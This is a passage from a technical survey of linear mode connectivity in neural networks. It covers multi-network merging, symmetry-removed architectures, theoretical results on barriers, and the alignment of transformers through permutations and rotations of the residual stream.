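*Model Merging* gives every network a permutation into one shared ordering, so going from A to B to C and back always returns A unchanged. The method chooses these permutations together, across all layers and all networks. This consistency does not guarantee a low barrier. In the edge-detector example, any shared ordering would leave one pair badly matched. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of the average of five independently trained networks. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, and REPAIR is the correction for variance collapse.

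| Network and dataset | No alignment | MergeMany | Shared ordering | MergeMany and REPAIR | Shared ordering and REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, EMNIST | 3 | 86 | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 69 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 57 | 62 |

For the convolutional networks, consistent orderings helped much less than REPAIR, and the merged networks were still far less accurate than a normal VGG-16 or ResNet. Width helped here too, and the barrier disappeared when the method merged three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at 16 times the standard width.

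Using one of the networks as the reference would also give consistent orderings, but the merged accuracy depends on which network is chosen. With five ResNet-20s at four times the standard width, one reference gave a merged accuracy of only 65%. The shared ordering did as well as the best reference.

*Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2025) gives the most direct support for strong connectivity. It confirms that methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into the same low-loss region. It also extends learned matching, which adjusts permutations to lower the loss of an averaged network, to more than two networks. The merged network had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all pairs of reordered networks were small. The loss surface around the merged network also became flatter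 as the number of networks grew. The failures of MergeMany and of alignment through a third network may therefore come partly from the search methods.

### Removing the symmetry from the architecture

Another way to test the explanation is to remove the symmetry before training. Bürgin and colleagues describe several such schemes with one formula, in which a layer uses the weights

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

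where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. F and D are fixed and identical in every run, and training changes only W. If two neurons swap their trainable weights, their fixed weights stay behind, so the function generally changes.

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built "W-asymmetric" networks of this kind. For each neuron, they froze a random set of incoming weights at random constants and trained the rest. Each neuron has a different set of frozen weights, which distinguishes it from the others. The constants had to be large, typically about 1, compared with about 0.03 for a trainable weight.

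They also built "σ-asymmetric" networks, which have ordinary weights but a different activation function that multiplies each neuron's value by a number between 0 and 1. That number depends on a fixed random mixture of all the values in the layer. The table gives the test-loss barrier at the midpoint between independent runs, with weight matching only where stated.

| Network and dataset | Standard | Standard, weight matching | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
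|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet at 8× width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, ogbn-arXiv | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The W-asymmetric networks had lower barriers without alignment than standard networks had after alignment. Lim and colleagues suggest that weight matching may have missed the best permutations, that symmetries other than permutation may matter, or that W-asymmetric networks may differ in some other way. The trained W-asymmetric networks were often as far apart in weight space as standard ones, so closeness does not explain why they connected.

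The σ-asymmetric networks are harder to explain. Lim and colleagues proved that this activation function has no permutation symmetry, yet the barriers remained high.

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) proposes syre, which adds a small random constant to every weight and relies on weight decay. In its experiments, every entry of D is 1, so the data loss depends only on F + W and doesn't change when two neurons swap their total weights. But weight decay penalizes the size of W, the distance between the total weights and F, which generally does change when neurons swap. The constants did not noticeably affect a ResNet's performance when their scale was below 0.2.

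### Asymmetric networks with interchangeable neurons

Bürgin and colleagues tested whether removing a symmetry in theory also removes it in practice. They trained perceptrons on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, with eight pairs of networks for each design. In some of the W-asymmetric networks, the frozen weights were large constants, as in the original design, and in others they were zero.

With large constants, the perceptrons connected without alignment, and the ResNets did so to some degree. With zeros, the barrier between perceptrons was high, as in standard networks, and activation matching lowered it about as well as it does in standard networks. Yet Lim and colleagues had proved that W-asymmetric perceptrons with zeros have no permutation symmetry of the usual kind, provided that each neuron has a different set of frozen weights. Alignment also lowered the barrier for ResNets with syre.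 (To align asymmetric networks, Bürgin and colleagues treated F + D ⊙ W as the weights of an ordinary network, which they could reorder freely.)

They explain these results with neuron identifiability, meaning that independent runs consistently assign the same feature to the same neuron. Whether this happens depends on what the neurons can compute from the inputs they receive and how large their weights must be to do it. For each neuron and function, they define the realization cost as the smallest weight norm with which the neuron can compute that function on the data. Weight decay favours small norms, and gradient descent also tends toward them. If swapping two neurons' roles would greatly raise the total cost, training should usually produce the assignment with the lower cost.

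Their example has two neurons and four inputs that carry only two independent signals, s and t. The inputs are

x = (s, εs, t, εt)

where ε is between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 has connections only to the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only to the second and third, so the neurons are not interchangeable on paper. Suppose one neuron must detect s and the other t, each with strength 1.

- If neuron 1 detects s and neuron 2 detects t, each needs a single weight of 1. The sum of squared weights is 2.
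- If they swap roles, neuron 1 must read t from the faint copy εt, and neuron 2 must read s from εs. Each needs a weight of 1/ε, so the sum is 2/ε².

With ε = 0.1, swapping roles raises the sum from 2 to 200, and all runs should end up with the same assignment. With ε = 1, the sum is 2 for both assignments, so the neurons are fully interchangeable on this data even though they have different connections. With ε = 0, neither neuron can take over the other's role.

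Missing connections therefore distinguish neurons only when the data make those connections matter. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with 20 inputs, copying each of two random numbers into t of them. Each connection in the hidden layer was trainable with probability 0.15 and otherwise fixed at zero. With one copy of each number, independent runs had LMC without alignment, but with ten copies there was a large barrier between them. The chance that a neuron has a trainable connection to a given number is 15% with one copy and about 80% with ten, so with ten copies most neurons can replace one another.

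### How fixed constants identify neurons

Large constants in F have a more reliable effect. Suppose every entry of D is 1, neurons i and j have fixed weights fᵢ and fⱼ, and the features they compute need total weights aᵢ and aⱼ. The trained part of neuron i must then be aᵢ − fᵢ. If the neurons swap features, the sum of squared trained weights rises by

2(aᵢ − aⱼ)·(fᵢ − fⱼ)

When the trained part is small, aᵢ is close to fᵢ, and the penalty for swapping is about 2‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖². Only directions in which the data vary count toward this distance.

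If the data vary in only a few directions, a wide layer will contain some neurons whose fixed weights are nearly the same in those directions, and swapping these neurons changes the network's output little. Bürgin and colleagues proved that, for m neurons with random fixed weights and data that vary in k directions, the smallest gap between two neurons' fixed weights is at least of order √k·m^(−2/k). They also trained W-asymmetric perceptrons with 64 neurons per layer on artificial data. The last column of the table gives the fall in training accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, averaged over two pairs of networks.

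| Directions in the data (k) | m^(−2/k) for m = 64 | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 6.1 |

The architecture has no exact permutation symmetry in any of the three rows, but the barrier is large when neurons are nearly interchangeable and small when they are not.

The networks' activations show that large constants also fix the neurons' roles with real images. Bürgin and colleagues compared the original neuron order of two networks with the best order activation matching could find. As the constants grew, the original order became nearly as good as the best one, while random orders remained much worse.

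### Other effects of the fixed constants

The success of networks with large constants is weaker evidence about permutations than it first appears, because the constants also make independent runs alike in other ways. When every entry of D is 1, training W is the same as training an ordinary network that starts at F plus a random initialisation, with weight decay pulling it toward F rather than zero. If F is large compared with the random part, all runs start from nearly the same weights, so they resemble copies forked at step 0 more than independent runs.

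Large constants also make a layer behave more like a linear function of its trainable weights. If the fixed part of a ReLU neuron's input dominates, it determines for nearly every example whether the neuron is active. The same neurons are then active in both networks and everywhere on the line between them, so the layer's output at the midpoint is close to the average of its outputs in the two networks. For a single layer with normally distributed inputs, Bürgin and colleagues proved that the deviation from this average is at most of order β^1.5 if the trained part is at most a fraction β of the fixed part. This near-linearity would lower the barrier whatever the symmetries of the network.

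The constants also limit what the network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with small trained weights stays close to a network with fixed random features and cannot approximate certain functions well. Lim and colleagues found that asymmetric networks can take longer to train, especially when their settings make them less like standard networks.

The networks with frozen zeros avoid the confounding effects of large shared constants. They have no exact permutation symmetry, yet there was still a barrier between independent runs, and matching neurons by their activations still lowered it. The barrier therefore does not require an exact symmetry. It is enough that different neurons can fill the same roles with similar loss, so that the random initial weights determine each neuron's role.

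## What has been proved about linear connectivity

Experiments show which networks are linearly connected, but not why training produces them. Existing proofs explain this in simpler cases. Some cover copies of a network trained from the same starting point, and others cover independently trained networks whose neurons can be reordered.

### Copies that stay near their starting point

If a network's output were linear in its weights, no barrier could separate two solutions. Take the first-order expansion of the network around its starting weights θ₀:

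f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

On the linear path between two copies, the output of this approximate network is exactly the weighted average of the copies' outputs:

f_lin(x; θ(α)) = (1−α)·f_lin(x; θ₁) + α·f_lin(x; θ₂)

Cross-entropy and squared error are convex functions of the output, so the loss of this average is at most the same weighted average of the two losses, and the interpolated barrier is zero.

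The barrier is small for a real network that stays close to its expansion. Suppose the expansion's output differs from the network's by at most ε everywhere within some distance of θ₀, and both copies finish training within that distance. Every point on the line between them is then within it too. If the loss changes by at most G per unit change in the output, the barrier is at most 2Gε.

The network f(x) = w₂w₁x, which has one neuron and no activation function, illustrates the approximation. If the target is y = x, the exact solutions lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The expansion around the point (1, 1) is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x, whose solutions lie on the straight line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The curve and the line almost coincide near (1, 1), so the midpoint between two exact solutions there is almost a solution. For example, the midpoint between (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909) multiplies x by 1.002.

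The linear approximation fails when training moves the weights far enough to change the network's derivatives, which happens in the first few epochs at ordinary widths and learning rates. A network that stayed in the linear regime from the start would be stable from step 0, but according to *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024), copies usually have to share around the first 10% of training to be stable.

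A barrier between a network's initial and final weights is also a sign that the linear approximation has failed. In the linear regime the loss is convex, so it could not rise above its starting value on the line between these weights. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) discusses networks with a high barrier on this line, which suggests that gradient descent moved from one locally convex region to another.

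One can also linearize the network around the weights at a later fork point, so only the training after the fork has to stay in the linear regime. This condition is stricter than linear mode connectivity requires, because ResNet-20 copies trained at normal learning rates become connected well before it holds.

The argument doesn't cover independent runs, because each run has its own starting point and its own expansion.

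### Random networks with one hidden layer

The theorem that Entezari and colleagues proved alongside their conjecture concerns untrained networks of the form

f(x) = v·σ(Ux)

with d inputs, h hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The entries of U are uniformly random between −1/√d and 1/√d, and those of v between −1/√h and 1/√h. For an input of length √d, with high probability there is a reordering of the second network's neurons for which the output of the averaged network differs from the average of the two outputs by at most the order of

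h^(−1/(2d+4))

up to logarithmic factors. The error goes to zero as the layer gets wider, and the loss barrier goes with it if the loss is convex.

The weakness of this result is that the error falls very slowly as width grows. With d = 10 the exponent is −1/24, so halving the error takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times the width. A layer of a million neurons reduces the factor h^(−1/24) only to 0.56. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving the error would take about 10⁴⁷³ times the width.

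The rate is slow because every neuron needs a close partner in the other network. A neuron's incoming weights are a point in d dimensions, so two random networks give two random sets of points. In ten dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbouring points takes about 2¹⁰ times as many points.

Entezari and colleagues thought a longer proof might extend the theorem to networks that train in the linear regime, but they left this for future work. The extension is plausible because weights that hardly move during training would keep whatever match they had at the start.

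### Neurons as samples from one distribution

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, proved a result that includes training. They write a network with one hidden layer of N neurons as an average:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

Each neuron is a point (aᵢ, wᵢ), and the output depends only on the cloud of points, not on their order. The argument then runs as follows:

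1. **Training as a moving cloud.** When N is large and the learning rate is small, an equation determines how the distribution of neurons changes during training. Earlier work on this "mean-field" limit had shown that the neurons evolve almost independently of one another.
2. **Two samples.** Two independent runs of the same length follow the same equation, so after training their neurons are approximately two random samples from the same distribution.
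3. **Matching.** Optimal transport asks for the cheapest way to move one cloud of points onto another. With two clouds of equal size, the cheapest plan never needs to split a point, so it is a permutation. The average cost of this plan measures the distance between the clouds.
4. **Closeness.** Two large samples from one distribution lie close together, so the plan pairs each neuron with a similar one.
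5. **Averaging.** The average of two similar neurons behaves like both of them, so the network's output on the linear path is close to the weighted average of the endpoints' outputs.

For any chosen tolerance and probability, the theorem guarantees a suitable permutation if the network is wide enough and its learning rate small enough. The same permutation works for almost every input and along the whole line. For squared error, the barrier is then below the tolerance. Earlier proofs in this setting established only a curved path.

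The theorem assumes a bounded activation function, such as the sigmoid. This excludes ReLU, though Ferbach and colleagues note that a weaker condition would be enough. The data and the initial weights must also be bounded, and the allowed learning rate depends on the network's width.

### Deeper networks and the dimension of the weights

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the neurons in a network with one hidden layer are independent samples from one distribution. For networks with more hidden layers, they assume that this holds within each layer. The assumption is true at initialisation, but whether it remains approximately true in deep networks after training is an open question.

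The proof, which allows ReLU activations, matches one layer at a time, starting from the input, and tracks how the errors accumulate. The matching error depends on the dimension of the space containing the neurons' weight vectors. With m samples in n dimensions, the typical distance between matched points is about m^(−1/n) when n is at least 5. To reach an error of ε with d inputs, the first hidden layer needs a width of about ε^(−d), compared with ε^(−(2d+4)) in the theorem of Entezari and colleagues. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the width, rather than 17 million times.

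The requirement grows very quickly with depth, because a neuron in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for each neuron in the first. If m̃ₗ is the required width of layer ℓ, then ignoring constants and logarithms

m̃ₗ ≈ (1/ε)^(m̃ₗ₋₁)

With five inputs and ε = 1/2, the first layer needs 32 neurons, the second needs 2³² (about 4.3 billion), and the third would need about 2 to the power of 4.3 billion.

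Ferbach and colleagues sort the neurons of a wide layer into groups with nearly equal activations and treat each group as one neuron. Otherwise, making the first layer wider than necessary would raise the width required of the second. With the grouping, the exponent depends on the number of groups, so the theorem also covers networks whose layers all have the same, very large width.

They also proved that the rate cannot be improved for independent neurons whose weights spread out in every direction. Even with the best permutation, the outputs of two such layers differ by at least order m^(−1/n). This result does not set a lower limit on the loss barrier.

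If trained weights vary mostly in k directions, k replaces the full dimension in the exponent of the required width. A layer that takes input from 50 groups of neurons but whose weights vary mainly in ten directions would need a width of about (1/ε)¹⁰ instead of (1/ε)⁵⁰. This holds only up to a certain width, beyond which the small variation in the other directions matters again. The experiments on averaging without matching showed that the trained weights of very wide networks have low effective rank.

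To test the role of dimension, Ferbach and colleagues trained perceptrons with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, using SGD with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. For each matching method, they estimated the dimension of the matrix S that the method compares, using

tr(S)² / tr(S²)

which equals k if S has k equal nonzero eigenvalues and no others. Methods that worked with a lower dimension generally gave lower barriers, though the pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate. Results with Adam were too unclear for them to report.

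The theory also led to a new form of weight matching. It ignores differences between two neurons' weights in directions where the layer's inputs hardly vary, since those differences hardly affect the output. This method gave consistently lower barriers than a plain layer-by-layer comparison of the weights.

### Networks that learn from a known teacher

Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, chose a problem simple enough to list every solution. A "teacher" network with M ReLU neurons produces the training targets, and a "student" with m neurons has to reproduce them:

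teacher: Σⱼ σ(wⱼ*·x), student: Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

The teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The inputs are uniformly random points on a sphere, and the loss is the squared error. If m ≥ M, a student has zero loss exactly when each of its neurons is zero or points in the same direction as some teacher neuron, and the lengths of the student neurons in each teacher direction add up to 1.

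Two solutions can therefore differ in how many student neurons copy each teacher neuron. If these counts match, some reordering of the neurons makes the loss zero everywhere on the line between the solutions. Otherwise, every reordering pairs at least one student neuron with a student neuron that copies a different teacher neuron.

For example, suppose that the teacher is σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) and that the students have three neurons:

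| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student A** | 0.5 along x₁ | 1 along x₂ | 0.5 along x₁ |
| **Student B** | 1 along x₁ | 0.5 along x₂ | 0.5 along x₂ |

The first two pairs match, but the third does not. The midpoint network computes

0.75σ(x₁) + 0.75σ(x₂) + 0.25σ(x₁ + x₂)

This output is correct when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and too low by min(|x₁|, |x₂|)/4 when their signs differ. The barrier is small but nonzero, and only the mismatched pair causes it.

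To find out how common mismatches are, Zhan and colleagues assume that each teacher neuron gets one student neuron and that training is equally likely to assign each of the remaining m − M to any teacher neuron. They also assume that no student neuron is zero and that the lengths in each direction are a uniformly random division of their total, which is 1.

Under these assumptions, the share of student neurons that find a partner of the same type falls as the width grows beyond M, and then rises toward 1. Zhan and colleagues place the lowest point at m = 2M for large M. (Their formula gives an overlap of 73.8% there and a marginally lower 73.5% near m = 2.3M.) They also proved that the barrier after reordering falls at least as fast as the order of

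m^(−1/2)

so halving this bound takes four times the width, whatever the dimension of the input. The proof uses one more approximation, that the matched neurons make up the same share of the total length for every teacher neuron.

The rate does not require the enormous widths of the earlier theorems because the trained neurons all lie along M fixed directions, and neurons along the same direction differ only in length. The remaining mismatch between two networks comes from random differences in how many student neurons copy each teacher neuron. In a wide network, these differences are on the order of the square root of that number, so the unmatched share shrinks like 1/√m.

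Zhan and colleagues simulated the barrier between students that were either trained with SGD or drawn at random from the set of solutions. After reordering, the barrier is zero at m = M, where the student has no spare neurons. In the simulations, it rose to a peak at m = 2M and then fell. Students with fewer neurons than the teacher also had a barrier, because two students can copy different subsets of the teacher's neurons. This barrier shrank as m approached M.

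Reordering lowered the barrier by up to about a hundredfold. Similarly, for four-layer perceptrons on MNIST, the barrier after matching first rose and then fell as the width increased from 15 to 100.

The assumption of evenly distributed solutions held for small learning rates. At large learning rates, gradient descent left some student neurons at zero. Pairing these zero neurons with each other does not raise the barrier, and at large widths the barrier was slightly lower between trained students than between randomly drawn solutions.

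### Disconnected solutions and unlimited barriers

Zhao and colleagues studied which solutions are connected by a path of any shape, without assuming anything about how training finds them. Their networks multiply the input by l square matrices with no activation function. To reach zero loss, the product of these matrices must equal an invertible matrix that the data determine. The set of zero-loss weights then splits into 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are.

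The pieces differ in the signs of the matrices' determinants. For example, a network with two matrices and two hidden neurons can compute the target y = x if both matrices are the identity, with determinant 1. It can also do so if both matrices swap the two coordinates, with determinant −1, because swapping twice restores the input. On any continuous path between these solutions, even a curved one, the first matrix must have determinant 0 at some point. There it discards part of the input, so the loss rises.

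The second solution is the first with its hidden neurons reordered, so undoing the reordering removes the barrier. Zhao and colleagues proved that in such networks, if each layer has at least two neurons, one can always reorder the neurons of one solution so that a path of zero loss joins it to the other. The path may not be straight, so this does not prove LMC.

Residual connections can also join pieces of the zero-loss set. In a network with three scalar weights, this set has four pieces, but adding a residual connection around the first two weights reduces this to three.

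Straight lines can fail even within one piece, because rescaling moves solutions arbitrarily far apart. In the network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the weights (1, 1) and (9, 1/9) both give f(x) = x. Their midpoint is (5, 5/9), which multiplies x by 25/9, or about 2.78. With (1, 1) and (λ, 1/λ), the midpoint multiplies x by

(2 + λ + 1/λ)/4

which grows without limit as λ does. A network with a single hidden neuron has no other ordering, so no permutation helps.

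Zhao and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in much larger networks. Their proof assumes that the activation function before the last layer allows rescaling, as leaky ReLU does, that the targets are not all zero, and that a zero-loss solution exists. For any number b, there are two zero-loss solutions with a barrier higher than b on the line between them. Under one more condition, this remains true after any reordering of the last hidden layer's neurons. They did not rule out that also reordering the other layers would lower the barrier.

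These examples need very large weights. Zhao and colleagues proved that bounding the size of the weights also bounds the barrier between rescaled copies, though the bound may be high. They suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of solutions. In the network with one neuron, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so with very small training steps w₁² − w₂² never changes. This difference is 0 at (1, 1), about 81 at (9, 1/9) and about −81 at (1/9, 9). Training that starts from small weights would therefore never end at either of the last two solutions.

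Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved a bound on the rise in loss along paths that may be curved, but made no claim about straight lines. The bound applies to networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, where each neuron's incoming weights have length at most 1 and a penalty applies to the outgoing weights. Any two near-optimal settings of the weights, including ones that SGD would not find, are connected by a path along which the loss rises by at most the order of m^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of inputs.

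### How the assumptions compare with trained networks

| Result | Main assumptions | Networks in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-regime argument | weights stay near a shared start | ResNet-20's tangent kernel changes quickly in early training |
| Entezari and colleagues | one hidden layer, untrained | many trained layers |
| Ferbach and colleagues, one hidden layer | bounded activation, small learning rate | ReLU and ordinary learning rates |
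| Ferbach and colleagues, deep | independent neurons in each layer | unknown after training |
| Zhan and colleagues | known teacher, uniform inputs, evenly distributed solutions | natural images, no known teacher |

No theorem in the table applies to a trained ResNet or VGG network of ordinary size. Even the very wide ResNet-20s that Ainsworth and colleagues connected are far narrower than the theorems on independent neurons require.

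The proofs for independent neurons also rely on matched neurons being nearly identical to make the barrier small, but the trained networks that Ito and colleagues connected were still far apart after matching.

The theorem by Zhou and colleagues assumes commutativity and weak additivity. These conditions fit trained networks better, but nobody has yet proved that SGD produces deep networks that satisfy them.

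## Transformers trained from different initialisations

Most experiments on independent runs use perceptrons or convolutional networks. Transformers have more kinds of symmetry, and reordering one transformer's neurons to match another's usually leaves a large loss barrier between them.

### Which changes preserve a transformer's function

A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word, or patch of an image) by a vector of d numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, a small perceptron that processes each token separately. Each block takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. This running total, called the residual stream, goes from the first layer to the last.

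Reordering the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block leaves its output unchanged, as in any perceptron. The same is true of the heads in an attention block, because their outputs are summed. Each layer can have its own ordering of neurons and of heads.

Each head also has a continuous symmetry. It has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, but its behaviour depends only on two products. W_Q·W_Kᵀ determines how strongly tokens attend to each other, and W_V·W_O determines what information moves between them. No activation function separates the two matrices in either product, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

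Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, used rotations of this kind to align Vision Transformers, which classify images. This brought the networks closer together than permutation methods did, but the averaged network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the level of guessing.

The residual stream is much more constrained than the hidden neurons. As in a ResNet, all the blocks that share the stream must use the same change of coordinates, which in a transformer means every layer from the input embeddings to the output. A model with six layers, 2,048 hidden neurons per layer and 512 numbers per token has six independent neuron orderings, but only one transformation of the stream's 512 coordinates.

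### How normalisation restricts the residual stream

The normalisation layers restrict which rotations of the residual stream leave the network's function unchanged. The blocks alone would allow any rotation, since the weight matrices that read from and write to the stream can absorb it. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and BERT use, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a learned offset at the end.

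Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which transformations each type allows.

| Normalisation | Allowed change to the residual stream |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm | any permutation, plus one sign flip of all coordinates together |
| RMSNorm | any permutation, with a separate sign for each coordinate |
| Either type, with gains moved into neighbouring weights | any rotation or reflection |

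LayerNorm rules out flipping the signs of individual coordinates because this changes the mean. RMSNorm allows these flips, but its gains rule out most rotations. For example, with two coordinates and gains of 2 and 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (1.70, 1.13). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees should rotate this output to (0.4, 2.0). Dividing the rotated input by its root mean square gives (−0.2, 1.4), so the new gains would have to be −2 and 1.43. The same calculation for the input (4, 3) gives gains of 5 and 1.57, so no single pair of gains works for both inputs.

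If two coordinates have the same gain in every normalisation layer, rotations that mix them are also possible. Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

One can multiply the normalization gains into the next weight matrices and fold LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights in a similar way. The model then computes the same function and allows any rotation of the residual stream. Because a rotation mixes coordinates, it no longer makes sense to ask which coordinate of one model corresponds to which in another.

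If a coordinate's sign is flipped, its correlation with its true partner is −1, so a matching method that looks for the highest correlation avoids that partner. Sweeney randomly relabelled the coordinates of RMSNorm models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tried to recover the permutation. Ordinary matching found about half of it, while matching on the absolute value of the correlation found all of it.

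### Early attempts with permutations

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) matched five BERT models, which predict missing words in a text and differed here in random initialisation and data order. Verma and Elbayad paired units by the correlation of their activations on about 100,000 sentences from books, then measured the mean-based loss barrier on Wikipedia text for all ten pairs of models.

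Attention was matched in two stages. The first found the best pairing of features for every pair of heads, and the second used the resulting scores to match the heads. With only the feed-forward neurons matched, the barrier was 4.31. Matching features within heads but leaving the heads in their original order gave 4.13, and matching the heads as well gave 3.71. After matching, the average correlation between paired features was still no higher than 0.3.

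Permuting the residual stream alone raised the barrier from 4.95 to between 7.3 and 7.6, depending on which layers' activations determined the permutation. Even when Verma and Elbayad allowed a different permutation at each point in the stream, which changes the model's function, the barrier was 9.38. They also fine-tuned the five models on eight language tasks. Matching lowered the barrier for six and raised it for two.

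Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023) extended Singh and Jaggi's transport method to transformers in *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*. They trained Vision Transformers from different initialisations on CIFAR-10 and averaged them in pairs, either matching neurons one to one or splitting each neuron between several partners (soft alignment).

| Alignment before averaging | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
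|---|---|
| Original networks | 92.3% |
| None | 7.6% |
| One-to-one, from activations | 24.5% |
| Soft, from weights | 57.2% |
| Soft, from activations | 60.9% |

Soft alignment greatly improved the averaged network but still left it 31 points below the originals. Soft alignment also doesn't preserve the function of the network it transforms, so these results do not measure a barrier between two trained solutions. After further training, the merged networks slightly outperformed the originals on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but that training moved them off the line between the aligned networks.

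### Rotating the residual stream

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allow each part of the transformer the symmetry that suits it. For two models with L layers, they estimate

- one orthogonal matrix O (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) for the whole residual stream
- L permutation matrices for the feed-forward neurons
- L "semi-permutation" matrices for the attention heads.

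A semi-permutation is a matrix with nonnegative entries in which each column sums to 1 and each row has at most one positive entry. It can split a unit into scaled copies. For example, two heads with the same attention pattern can each supply part of one head's output. If the two models have the same number of heads, the matrix is square and must be an ordinary permutation, so the extra freedom matters only when the number of heads differs.

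Theus and colleagues compare the heads' two products instead of their four separate matrices, so the continuous symmetry inside each head drops out. They tested three ways to align the models:

1. **Activation matching** is Verma and Elbayad's method.
2. **Weight matching** pairs feed-forward neurons as it does in perceptrons, and heads by the distance between their products. It chooses O to minimize ‖Rᴬ − RᴮO‖², where Rᴬ and Rᴮ collect the weights along the residual stream. This last problem has an exact solution, and the procedure again goes through its steps several times.
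3. **Learned matching** starts from the weight-matching result and, as before, adjusts the alignment to lower the training loss of the averaged model. Instead of the exact midpoint, it uses mixtures with a random share of 40% to 60% for the first model. The models' own weights stay fixed.

Theus and colleagues trained the Vision Transformers with four random seeds, using 6 layers, 8 heads, 256-dimensional token embeddings and 512 hidden neurons per layer. The language models were two small versions of GPT-2 with 6 layers, 8 heads, 512-dimensional token embeddings and 2,048 hidden neurons per layer, trained for five epochs on BookCorpus. The table gives the interpolated barrier in test loss.

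| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching removed the loss barrier completely for the Vision Transformers but left a barrier of 0.41 for GPT-2. That barrier multiplies perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, by about 1.5, compared with about 77 without matching.

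The "permutations only" row differs from full learned matching only in how it treats the residual stream, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the rotation. For both kinds of model, replacing the permutation with a rotation reduced a clear barrier to a much smaller one or none. Weight matching also improved over five rounds when it used rotations, but hardly at all when it used permutations.

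Learned matching reached a zero barrier for Vision Transformers within one or two epochs when it started from the weight matching solution, but a barrier remained after 15 epochs without this start. Learned matching left the permutations almost unchanged and made small corrections to the rotation. This suggests that a better estimate of the rotation from the weights alone could bring weight matching much closer to learned matching.

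Searching for a rotation is far more limited than searching for a curved path. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable parameters, whereas the Vision Transformer's layers have about 3 million weights, and every rotation leaves the second network's function unchanged. Theus and colleagues also measured the barrier on test data, so the result is not an artefact of fitting the alignment to the training images.

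However, the straight line here runs between rewritten versions of the models, in which each head consists of its two matrix products. Averaging these products instead of the original matrices avoids the barriers that rescaling can create, for example when a head doubles its queries and halves its keys. But each head of the Vision Transformer has only 32 internal dimensions, so its products have a rank of at most 32. The average of two such products can have a rank of up to 64, so the midpoint network may not fit into the original architecture.

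Theus and colleagues also connected a Vision Transformer whose residual stream has 256 numbers per token to one with 512, since a rotation can map the smaller stream into the larger. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and they found zero-barrier paths only by shifting the interpolation toward the larger model.

### Mixtures of experts

Some transformers replace the feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, which consists of several networks and a gate that sets how much each contributes. The gate gives expert i the score Wᵢx + bᵢ, and softmax turns the scores into shares. Swapping whole experts along with their gate weights and biases leaves the output unchanged. Adding the same vector to every Wᵢ, or the same number to every bᵢ, also leaves it unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

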